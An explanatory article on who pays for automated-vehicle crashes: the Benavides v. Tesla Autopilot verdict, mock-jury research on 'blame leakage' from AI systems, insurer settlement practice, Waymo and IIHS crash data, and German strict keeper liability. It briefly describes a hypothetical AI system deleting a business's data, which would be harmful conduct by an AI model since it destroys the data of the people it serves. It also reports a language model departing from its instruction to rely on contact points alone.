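On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that McGee told the police he would have had a clear view of the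 junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had been watching the road. In a motion it filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) added that his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that the car's design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads that didn't suit it, the system did too little to keep them attentive, and its automatic braking ignored hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee alone had caused it.

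The jury put McGee at 67% and Tesla at 33%. It assessed damages at $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the estate. Tesla's share was $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.47 million to the estate, so it owed $42.57 million of the $129 million in total compensation.

McGee's share was the other $86.43 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so they will presumably get no more of that share than he agreed to pay. Under joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for the rest.

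The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The fault percentages did not reduce this sum, so more than four-fifths of the $242.57 million award did not depend on how the jury divided the loss.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensation Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed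 the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Business and insurance groups also supported Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that such verdicts turn manufacturers into insurers of every injury connected with an innovative product, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving out safety features. The punitive damages may well have that effect. The argument is weaker against the compensatory damages, because an insurer of every injury would have paid all $129 million, even without a finding of a defect.

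*Benavides* concerned driver assistance and a driver who admitted that he wasn't looking at the road. The case is evidence of how a jury divides fault, but not of what a jury would do if no one were at fault.

Tesla's 33% was not a finding of carelessness, because the plaintiffs took only strict-liability claims to trial, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla. The jurors had to weigh a man's inattention against a car's design and warnings, and they produced a percentage even though the two have no common unit. Jurors could perhaps also divide a loss among causes that involve no fault, if the law gave them a reason to.

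The award also depended on the luck of who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The finding about the car was worth $42.57 million to the bystanders, but if McGee had been the one suing, his 67% share would have left him with nothing in most states, as in the bottom row of the table above.

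The division of fault also depended on what the plaintiffs could prove. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, but according to Electrek, an outside researcher managed to recover it, and the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025. In its motion, filed before the sanctions, Tesla called the accusation of a cover-up false. Without such data, a victim may be unable to prove fault.

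### Where the AI's share went

An American verdict form has no line for an AI system, so we can't tell from a real verdict how much the jurors blamed the software. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults from the research platform Prolific to assign blame first with a line for the AI and then without one. Each participant judged two of four short stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. The stories, none of which involved driving, were about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

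The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned two rules for converting fault into damages and assigned percentages once more, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

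Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. They gave the AI some fault in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on its deployer. If a court accepted that division and each party owed only its own share, the victim of a $100,000 loss could recover at most $35,000.

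Three participants happened to give identical first answers about the manuscript, but they disagreed once they could no longer blame the AI. Under pure comparative fault, their choices would change the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
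| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B raised everyone else's share in proportion to its original size. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's, although the only new information was that the AI could not be at fault.

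Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against two baselines. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, as in A's answer. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. The second assumes that everyone's share should increase proportionally, as in B's answer. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The excess went to the victim alone in 10, the user alone in 13 and both in three.

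The lower figure is the better guide to whether people turn against victims. B's answer counts as leakage on the stricter measure even though B left everyone's relative fault unchanged. That measure also assumes that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, although an AI system is not a legal person. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case the researchers cite, the court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's own 45%.

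Raising the other shares in proportion is closer to what American courts usually do when nobody can pay one of the shares. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, one defendant was insolvent and the other two had shares of 10% and 40%. The court raised those to 20% and 80%.

Even the 27% might not carry over to a courtroom. Every participant could at first blame the AI and then lost that option, which real jurors never have. The experiment had no group that divided fault among three parties from the start, so it can't show whether such a group would have treated victims better.

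### Jurors near a cliff

The experiment's last phase bears on whether sympathetic jurors will find a little fault to get a victim paid. Some participants learned only rules without cliffs, while others learned one rule with a cliff, such as contributory negligence. If people bend the facts to reach a result, those who knew about a cliff should have shifted their fault percentages to the side of it that favors the victim.

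Across all four cliff rules, knowing the rule raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cliff, nine of them in the victim's favour.

Those numbers slightly understate the temptation, because many participants had no reason to move their answers. In the researchers' tables, 137 of the 258 answers began on the unfavourable side of a cliff and within the range the researchers had chosen as close to it. Even among these, only eight, or about 6%, crossed.

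Joint and several liability is the nearest comparison to the cyclist's problem, because moving a deployer from 0% to 1% can make it liable for a penniless user's share. Participants who learned this rule changed only two of the 58 answers in which they had put the deployer at 0%. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't readily invent fault. But in those stories the victim could often recover something from the user, at least in theory. The cyclist gets nothing from anyone unless the jury finds fault, which might put much more pressure on a juror.

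People who moved a share across a cutoff seldom mentioned money. One raised a deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the deployer had given assurances about data safety, though the story contained none. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. If real jurors behave like this, a judge could not tell from their verdict.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Participants answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it. When two parties had both caused harm by accident, the one with more duty and ability to prevent it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when a participant's answers about two parties were identical, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. People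 seem to be better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault, which is a problem when a single point can prevent a claimant from recovering anything.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. A victim could then collect a penniless user's share from the deployer. The rule wouldn't restore what victims lose when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to them. It also wouldn't help the cyclist, because it applies only to parties who were careless.

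### Blaming the driver or the machine

Driving experiments differ on whether people blame the machine more than the human. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied a human and a machine that share the driving, and found that people blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Nguyen and colleagues summarise both studies and explain that the result depends on the comparison.

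The two findings may be compatible. Awad and colleagues' participants judged a human and a machine that shared the driving, so they could excuse the machine by blaming the human. When an automated system drives alone, people have no human partner to blame, and they may compare the system with a human who would have been driving instead. If so, the sharing experiment is the better guide to cases like *Benavides*, in which the jury assigned the human twice as much fault as the manufacturer. The comparison of separate drivers is closer to a crash between a robotaxi and a human motorist. Awad and colleagues' result applies to cases in which both drivers made mistakes, so it can't show whom people would blame when neither did.

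One danger of sharing control is that the nearest human operator takes more than a fair share of the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term fits the supervising driver in Goudkamp's example, whose automation failed too late for anyone to step in. McGee is a weaker example, because he could have prevented the crash by looking up.

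But a manufacturer can help make its drivers inattentive. Robertson explains that partial automation encourages people to rely on it too much, which slows their reactions and makes supervision difficult. A jury that blamed only the driver for a resulting crash would ignore that effect of the design. The *Benavides* jury evidently took it into account, and perhaps the percentages helped, since jurors could hold McGee mainly responsible without excusing Tesla.

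Blame is also different from a duty to pay. Lima and colleagues found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm that machines cause, but expect developers to pay more. On the one-lane street, people might want the robotaxi company to compensate the cyclist without thinking it had done anything wrong. Under comparative fault, jurors can award that money only if they first find fault or a defect.

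None of these experiments can predict a verdict. Participants read a short description with settled facts, but much of a trial is spent arguing about the facts. Real jurors hear opposing experts, may see the injured person, and must decide together. They also set the damages, and can award more than the plaintiffs request. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $54 million for Angulo, and the jury awarded $70 million before the reduction for McGee's share. Mock-jury studies of doctors who use AI have similar limits.

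Real verdicts would be better evidence, but few exist because companies often settle. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, hit a fire truck on a California motorway at 70 mph. His family's lawyers blamed Tesla's advertising, and Tesla argued that he had ignored its warnings. A judge let the case go to a jury, which would have chosen between those accounts or divided the fault. Tesla settled first, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports, and the terms are confidential.

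## How insurers settle collisions with automated vehicles, and what the records show

Insurance employees called *adjusters* investigate claims from people hurt in road accidents and decide what to offer. Most claims end at this stage, without reaching a jury. An adjuster can pay a claim that would fail in court or refuse one that would succeed, so negligence law is only a rough guide to who bears a loss.

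### From notice to payment

After the collision on the one-lane street, the driver can claim under any first-party cover they have or against the keeper's liability insurer. First-party cover pays the loss minus the *deductible*, the initial amount that the customer bears. The cyclist may have only the claim against the keeper's insurer, plus any health insurance. A passenger in the robotaxi might do better, because Waymo provides medical cover for its passengers regardless of who was responsible.

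The adjuster then collects photographs, repair estimates, statements, any police report and whatever data the vehicles recorded, and judges each party's share of the fault. In theory adjusters do this as a jury would, but in practice their method is cruder. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, who studied American adjusters for *Settled Out of Court* (1970), found that they reduced negligence law to rules of thumb taken mostly from traffic law. For instance, a driver who hits another car from behind or ignores a stop sign pays.

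No such rule applies on a street where neither direction has priority. If both accounts are plausible, the adjusters may split the blame equally. Under pure comparative fault, the driver would then get $30,000 from the keeper's insurer, and the cyclist would get $20,000 from each side, which covers the whole $40,000 injury. In court, the driver and the cyclist would get nothing if the evidence showed that both sides had taken reasonable care.

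This kind of compromise depends on uncertainty. If the keeper's adjuster has video and logs showing that the robotaxi drove sensibly, the adjuster has much less reason to offer anything. Better data may therefore leave victims worse off when no one was at fault, because they currently benefit from the insurer's doubts.

Insurers also pay some claims they expect to win. If defending an $8,000 claim would cost $15,000, offering $5,000 makes sense even when the customer did nothing wrong. The claimant signs a release, and the insurer closes the file with a payment and no admission of fault. Whether an insurer paid is therefore weak evidence of whether anybody was careless.

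### Who holds the recordings

The robotaxi company has nearly all the useful data. Most modern cars contain an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the last few seconds before a crash. In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes that data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, and a robotaxi's owner is usually a company. The recorder could show that the robotaxi paused and then moved off, but only the company's own logs would show that the software had predicted the driver would wait.

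Before suing, the driver's insurer can ask for those logs and warn the company not to delete them. Once there is a lawsuit, the insurer can demand them through *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, though the company can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential. The insurer would then need an expert to interpret the logs, which may be worthwhile for a serious injury but hardly for minor damage such as a dented door.

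Police have also had difficulty getting crash footage from Waymo. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes crashes around Phoenix, Arizona, in which another driver hit a Waymo vehicle and left. In Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's number plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video, never received it, and eventually let the case go inactive. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order, citing privacy. Missy Cummings suggested that companies may not want to reveal how often their vehicles brake for hazards that aren't there, but offered no evidence that this explains the missing footage. Since police struggled to get footage even when Waymo was the victim, an insurer bringing a claim against it probably can't expect much voluntary help.

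Anyone can read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order, but the company involved writes the account of what happened. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read hundreds of these accounts and found that companies had redacted something in nearly all of them and blacked out some entirely. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund.

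Some insurers want a shared record instead. In *Liability and Safety*, Trüstedt proposes a Europe-wide database of every accident in autonomous mode, which manufacturers, regulators and insurers would run together. Trüstedt heads the property and casualty business of Allianz, a German insurer that stands to gain from access to the data. Still, the proposal would reduce the advantage of a company that now controls both the vehicle and the evidence. Much would depend on whether the cyclist, and not only the insurers, could use the database.

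### Recovery between insurers

Suppose the driver's own insurer covers the whole $60,000 loss except for a $1,000 deductible. It pays $59,000 and then pursues the keeper's insurer through subrogation, which means it takes over the driver's claim with all its weaknesses. If both insurers agree that the keeper was 30% at fault, the driver's insurer recovers $17,700.

Insurers that disagree seldom sue each other. Many American insurers have agreed to use ArbitrationForums, a non-profit organisation the industry set up, and to accept its decisions in motor disputes worth up to $100,000. Each side submits its evidence, and an arbitrator decides each side's percentage of fault. This is faster and cheaper than a trial, but the insurer asking for money must still prove fault. In the one-lane street case, the driver's insurer would fail to do so and would bear $59,000 of the loss, while the driver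 would bear the deductible.

Trüstedt explains that in Germany, by contrast, the victim has to show only that the damage occurred during the operation of a vehicle. The keeper's insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the software had a defect, the software's producer may bear the loss; otherwise the insurer has no product claim and covers the loss from its customers' premiums.

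In both countries, the insurer that pays first bears the loss if nobody was at fault. A rule about who deals with the victim, such as Britain's requirement that insurers of self-driving vehicles pay first, can therefore also determine who bears that loss.

### Knock-for-knock agreements

Insurers can agree to skip these recoveries. Under a *knock-for-knock* agreement, each insurer pays for the damage to its own customer's vehicle, whoever was to blame, and doesn't pursue the other insurer. British motor insurers commonly used these agreements for much of the twentieth century and largely abandoned them in the 1990s.

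An example with two insurers of similar size shows the attraction. Suppose their customers collide with each other 1,000 times a year, each collision does $5,000 of damage to each car, and each insurer's customers cause half the collisions. Each insurer owes the other $2.5 million. The payments cancel out, so proving fault doesn't change what either insurer ends up paying. If each recovery costs $300 in staff time and fees, the two insurers together waste $300,000 a year.

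A robotaxi fleet upsets that balance. Suppose human drivers are at fault in 850 of 1,000 collisions with the fleet, and the fleet is at fault in 150. With the same repair costs, the fleet's insurer would collect $4.25 million and pay out $0.75 million, so signing a knock-for-knock agreement would cost it $3.5 million a year. The loss could be higher, because even a minor impact can damage a robotaxi's expensive, exposed sensors. A fleet's insurer therefore has good reason to refuse an agreement that covers every collision, unless the other insurer regularly pays it the difference.

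An agreement limited to accidents without fault would be easier to accept, because neither insurer could have recovered anything in those cases. Each pays what it would have paid anyway and avoids an argument. But someone must identify those accidents, which can require the same investigation the agreement was supposed to avoid. The insurers could instead agree on a simpler test, for example that each pays for its own customer whenever two vehicles collide at low speed on a street without priority signs and neither has broken a traffic rule. Such a test would sometimes spare a careless driver's insurer from paying for the other side's losses, but over hundreds of small collisions those mistakes might roughly cancel out.

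Customers can still lose under these agreements. A driver who did nothing wrong may have to pay the deductible and lose a discount for a claim-free record. Drivers without cover for their own cars get nothing, because they have no insurer to pay them. The agreements usually cover vehicle damage but not injuries. In the one-lane street case, they would save the two insurers some money, but the cyclist would still be $40,000 out of pocket, the same as under the law.

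### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

The best-known insurance data on robotaxis come from *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, December 2024), which covers 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's vehicles had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Human-driven vehicles would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo's claims were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with only recent models that have modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

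Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, wrote the study together. The co-authors from Waymo included Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance. Few outsiders could have obtained the numbers, and joint authorship doesn't make them wrong. But both companies have a commercial interest in robotaxis, and nobody else can easily check how adjusters handled each file.

The study counted third-party liability claims and treated open claims as if they would end in a payment, which if anything makes Waymo's record look worse. It reports that insurers settled the claims under ordinary negligence law.

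With so few claims, the size of the reductions is uncertain. If claims occur at random, a count of two injury claims is compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7.2 (a 95% confidence interval). Against the 26 expected, the real reduction could be about 72% to 99%. The same calculation for the nine property claims gives 78% to 95%. Both reductions are large even at the low end, though these ranges treat the human figures as exact.

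Some of the difference might reflect how companies handle claims. Waymo usually has video from several cameras, while an ordinary motorist may have only a memory of the crash, so Waymo's adjusters can probably defeat weak claims more often. But people may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

Waymo (2024) overstated the data when it called the study robust evidence that it had "no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions". The study shows that Waymo seldom had to pay for the collisions under negligence law. But the robotaxi's keeper would not have to pay for the collision on the one-lane street under that law either, even though the robotaxi was as much a cause of it as the driver was.

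The result is also getting old. Waymo announced in February 2026 that its vehicles had driven 200 million miles without a human driver. The claims study covers about an eighth of that distance, and Waymo has changed its software many times since the study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) still relied on the result in June 2026.

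### The IIHS crash study

The IIHS researchers worked from crash reports instead of claims. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because a human was driving, the incident happened off the public road, or it wasn't a crash. That left 736 incidents.

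Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with those of human drivers. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that cause injuries. So Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the publicity a famous company attracts. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and treated all 159 as possibly police-reportable. The automated vehicle was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 23 of them (14%).

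IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes, its rate was slightly higher than the human one.

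Rear-end crashes are especially relevant to misread intentions, because if robotaxis brake unexpectedly, the drivers behind should hit them more often than they hit other cars. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's vehicles rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven vehicles. The 95% confidence interval for the second comparison runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no difference. But a large increase is unlikely, which is some evidence against the idea that robotaxis often cause serious rear-end crashes by surprising people.

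The results for cyclists are much less certain. Three of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a cyclist, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

About half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt, which helps to explain why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. Anyone injured in a collision with an empty robotaxi was outside it, and so can't use the medical cover for its passengers.

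### Blame and the crash reports

IIHS researchers judged that the robotaxi was not the primary contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes. They didn't assess the humans involved in the same way, so the finding doesn't establish that a careless human caused those 54 crashes. In any of them, another driver may have been careless, the two vehicles may have contributed about equally, or the crash may have been one that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

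A primary contributor wasn't necessarily careless, because the researchers judged what led to each collision, not whether anyone had taken reasonable care. They also didn't apply the adjusters' rule that the driver behind is always to blame. Across all companies, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, but the researchers considered it a definite or possible primary contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, then, the automated vehicle hadn't run into anyone.

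The companies' accounts may also affect who seems responsible. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other, based on the accounts that companies filed with NHTSA. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model's answer matched the record in only seven of these. Jang had instructed it to rely on the points of contact alone, but its answers still tended to follow the operators' accounts.

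Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model. The IIHS researchers identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in 9% of their 736 crashes. In Jang's data, the share was 10.7% based on the points of contact and 4.1% based on the model's output. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same problem affects the IIHS result much less.

Another of Jang's findings fits the story of the one-lane street. In several types of crash, the automated vehicle was much more likely than a human-driven one to be stationary at impact. When two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. A stationary vehicle looks blameless and often is, but one that stops partway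 through a manoeuvre can mislead the person next to it. A report that the vehicle "was stopped" at impact doesn't show whether that happened.

### Counting accidents without fault

The claims study can't measure how many accidents were nobody's fault, because an insurer that applies negligence law properly pays nothing for them. Such an accident appears in the data only if somebody pays anyway, perhaps to avoid legal costs, and then it looks like one that was somebody's fault.

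The two studies together give a very rough estimate of how many crashes the claims data leave out. At the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated, 25.3 million miles would produce about 32 reportable crashes. Waymo's vehicles produced 11 liability claims over that distance, and one crash can lead to both a property claim and an injury claim. So Waymo's insurers apparently paid nothing for at least 21 of the crashes, or about two-thirds. The periods don't match exactly, and if some of the claims came from collisions too small to be reportable, the number of crashes without a payment would be higher.

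In some of those unpaid crashes, the driver surely ran into the robotaxi through carelessness and had nothing to claim. In others, the victim may have used their own insurance or given up. In still others, perhaps both sides drove reasonably. Neither study can separate these groups, so we can't tell from them whether accidents without fault make up 1% of robotaxi crashes or 30%.

Insurers probably have better information. When adjusters close a claim without payment, they normally record why. If insurers distinguished between "our customer was not at fault" and "neither party was at fault", and published the totals, they would produce the first direct estimate of the residual loss. They would also need to include claims under first-party policies, since these cover much of the driver's side of such losses.

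### Pricing the risk

An insurer has to set a price before it has much data. The usual method is *credibility weighting*, which combines a customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z, the weight an insurer gives to a customer's own claims record, lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the customer accumulates experience. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has had one claim per million miles in a city, and the average across comparable cities is two. If Z is 0.46, the insurer assumes 1.54 claims per million miles. If Z is 0.12, it assumes 1.88, so the fleet's good local record hardly lowers the price.

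Those two values of Z are realistic. Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over roughly 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, and found weights for whole cities between 0.12 and 0.46. More than 90% of the miles came from three of the areas. A new city may have different junctions, weather and pedestrians, and every software update changes the driver the insurer covers. When Jang first tried standard assumptions, the predictions for hypothetical new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Jang fixed this by using tighter assumptions based on judgement rather than claims.

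The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an American trade body, has a similar complaint. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that, according to NAMIC, insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human ones. The IIHS study helps mainly with frequency, and only for one company. A fleet could have few crashes and still be expensive to insure if each damaged sensor costs thousands of dollars to replace.

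Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving system is engaged, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). That requires a reliable record of when the system was on, which would also be useful evidence after a crash. The discount could reflect good private data, but it could also be partly a way to attract customers in a new market, so it doesn't prove that the risk is low.

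Meanwhile, legislators have focused on making sure companies can pay large awards. PYMNTS counts 38 American states with rules on liability insurance for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Either minimum would cover the $100,000 loss on the one-lane street, but the company's liability insurer would owe none of it.

### Waymo's arrangement with Allianz

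In September 2026, Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners for its planned European service. The partnership includes fleet insurance, general and product liability cover, digital claims handling, vehicle recovery and joint safety research, according to *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026). It starts in Germany, where Waymo plans to launch in Munich at the end of 2027, and could extend to other countries. PYMNTS reports that it will also cover Waymo's launch in London.

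Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, treats Waymo's deal with Allianz as further evidence that liability was never a serious obstacle to robotaxis, and says the question was resolved centuries ago. That seems right about whether companies can buy insurance, but less convincing about accidents where no one was at fault, because the result still depends on which country the victim is in. Allianz can promise quick claims handling in Munich partly because German law already makes the keeper's insurer pay.

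Buying fleet and product cover from the same group could also remove a common source of delay. When different insurers cover a vehicle's keeper and its producer, each has a reason to blame the other's customer. If Allianz provides both policies, it gains little by proving that the software was at fault rather than the keeper, so it can pay the victim and close the file. But nobody may then investigate whether the software had a defect, as an independent insurer would have done to recover its money.

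The planned research might make up for some of that. Allianz has its own crash investigators, and Browning says the partners may publish joint findings once they have data from the service. Like the Swiss Re study, though, those findings would come from Waymo and a company that does business with it.

Allianz also insures many German motorists. When one of them collides with a Waymo vehicle, the same group may be paying for both sides. It would have little reason to spend money establishing which customer was at fault, so it might settle the claims on something close to a knock-for-knock basis without a signed agreement.

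## Strict liability: making the vehicle's keeper or the producer pay

If a careful robotaxi injures a cyclist in Munich, its keeper will normally have to pay, but the same accident in Phoenix might cost the keeper nothing. German law makes keepers strictly liable for harm from running a vehicle. Producers are strictly liable in many countries too, but only for harm from a defective product. Neither rule requires proof of carelessness, but if everything worked properly, only the keeper of the two can be liable.

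### The keeper's liability in Germany

Germany introduced keeper liability in 1909, when cars were still rare. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) now requires the keeper to pay for death, injury or property damage that occurs "during the operation of a motor vehicle" (juris, *Road Traffic Act*, official translation). The main defence is *force majeure*, which notes on the Act from Universität Augsburg define as an unforeseeable event from outside traffic and describe as extremely rare. A landslide might qualify, but a misunderstanding between two drivers would not, because it is an ordinary traffic event.

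German courts interpret "operation" broadly. The Augsburg notes list cases involving a stationary vehicle, a person who slipped after a crash and a dog that bit someone after a car hit it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has also applied the rule when a vehicle touched nobody but another road user swerved in reaction to it, even though the swerve turned out to be unnecessary. The keeper of a robotaxi could therefore be liable if its stopping or moving off misleads someone, even if it hits nothing.

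The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle for their own account and controls that use, as the German government explains in a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). A company that leased its robotaxis would still be their keeper, even though it didn't own them. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's liability insurer. A company that carries paying passengers can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for their injuries.

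The Act caps a keeper's liability for one accident at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Both caps double if an automated driving function caused the harm. Victims normally lose their rights under the Act if they don't notify the keeper within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable.

When Germany first regulated automated cars in 2017, it left its rules on accident liability essentially unaltered, as Magnus (2019) explains in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*. The Road Traffic Act exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h from strict liability, but not if they are driving autonomously, so the keeper of a slow delivery robot may be strictly liable.

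Until 2026 the exemption for slow vehicles also covered e-scooters, so their keepers weren't strictly liable and victims had to prove fault, usually by a rider they couldn't identify. In a case that reached the Bremen appeal court in 2023, a blind man fell over rental scooters on a pavement and was seriously hurt. The scooters were allowed to be there, and he recovered nothing from the rental company.

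The government's bill removed the exemption for e-scooters, and the Bundesrat, the upper house, let it pass in September, according to the news report *Opfer von E-Scooter-Unfällen sollen leichter an Geld kommen* (2026). Rental scooters make up about 20% of German e-scooters but cause about 40% of the harm to third parties. In the bill, the government argues that fleet operators should bear the risk because they receive most of the economic benefit, which is also the cyclist's argument against the robotaxi company.

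### When both sides have a vehicle

The driver on the one-lane street has a weaker claim than the cyclist, because the driver was also operating a dangerous machine. If the driver is the car's keeper, the two keepers share the loss under section 17 of the Act according to the circumstances, particularly how far each vehicle caused it.

German lawyers call the danger that a vehicle poses in traffic its *operating risk* (*Betriebsgefahr*). A heavy lorry has a higher operating risk than a small car, and a difficult turn creates more risk than driving straight ahead. A driver's carelessness adds to the risk, but a vehicle has some even when its driver does everything properly. Unlike a jury applying comparative fault, the court can therefore use operating risk to divide the loss when nobody is at fault. If two similar cars collide and neither keeper can show that the other vehicle contributed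 more, each keeper usually bears half the loss.

A keeper can escape this division by proving that the accident was an *unavoidable event*. Both the keeper and the driver must have taken every precaution the situation demanded, which is a stricter standard than reasonable care. German courts ask whether the accident would have happened even with the greatest possible care. Since the keeper has to prove this, the loss from an unexplained collision is usually divided.

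Autobahn cases show how demanding the standard is. On many stretches of autobahn, drivers may lawfully exceed the recommended maximum of 130 km/h. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held that drivers who do so normally can't call a collision unavoidable unless they prove that the crash would have been just as bad at 130. In a 2013 case, the other driver was at fault for carelessly changing lanes, but the Koblenz appeal court still left a driver who had been travelling at about 200 km/h with 40% of the loss because that speed, though lawful, created extra danger.

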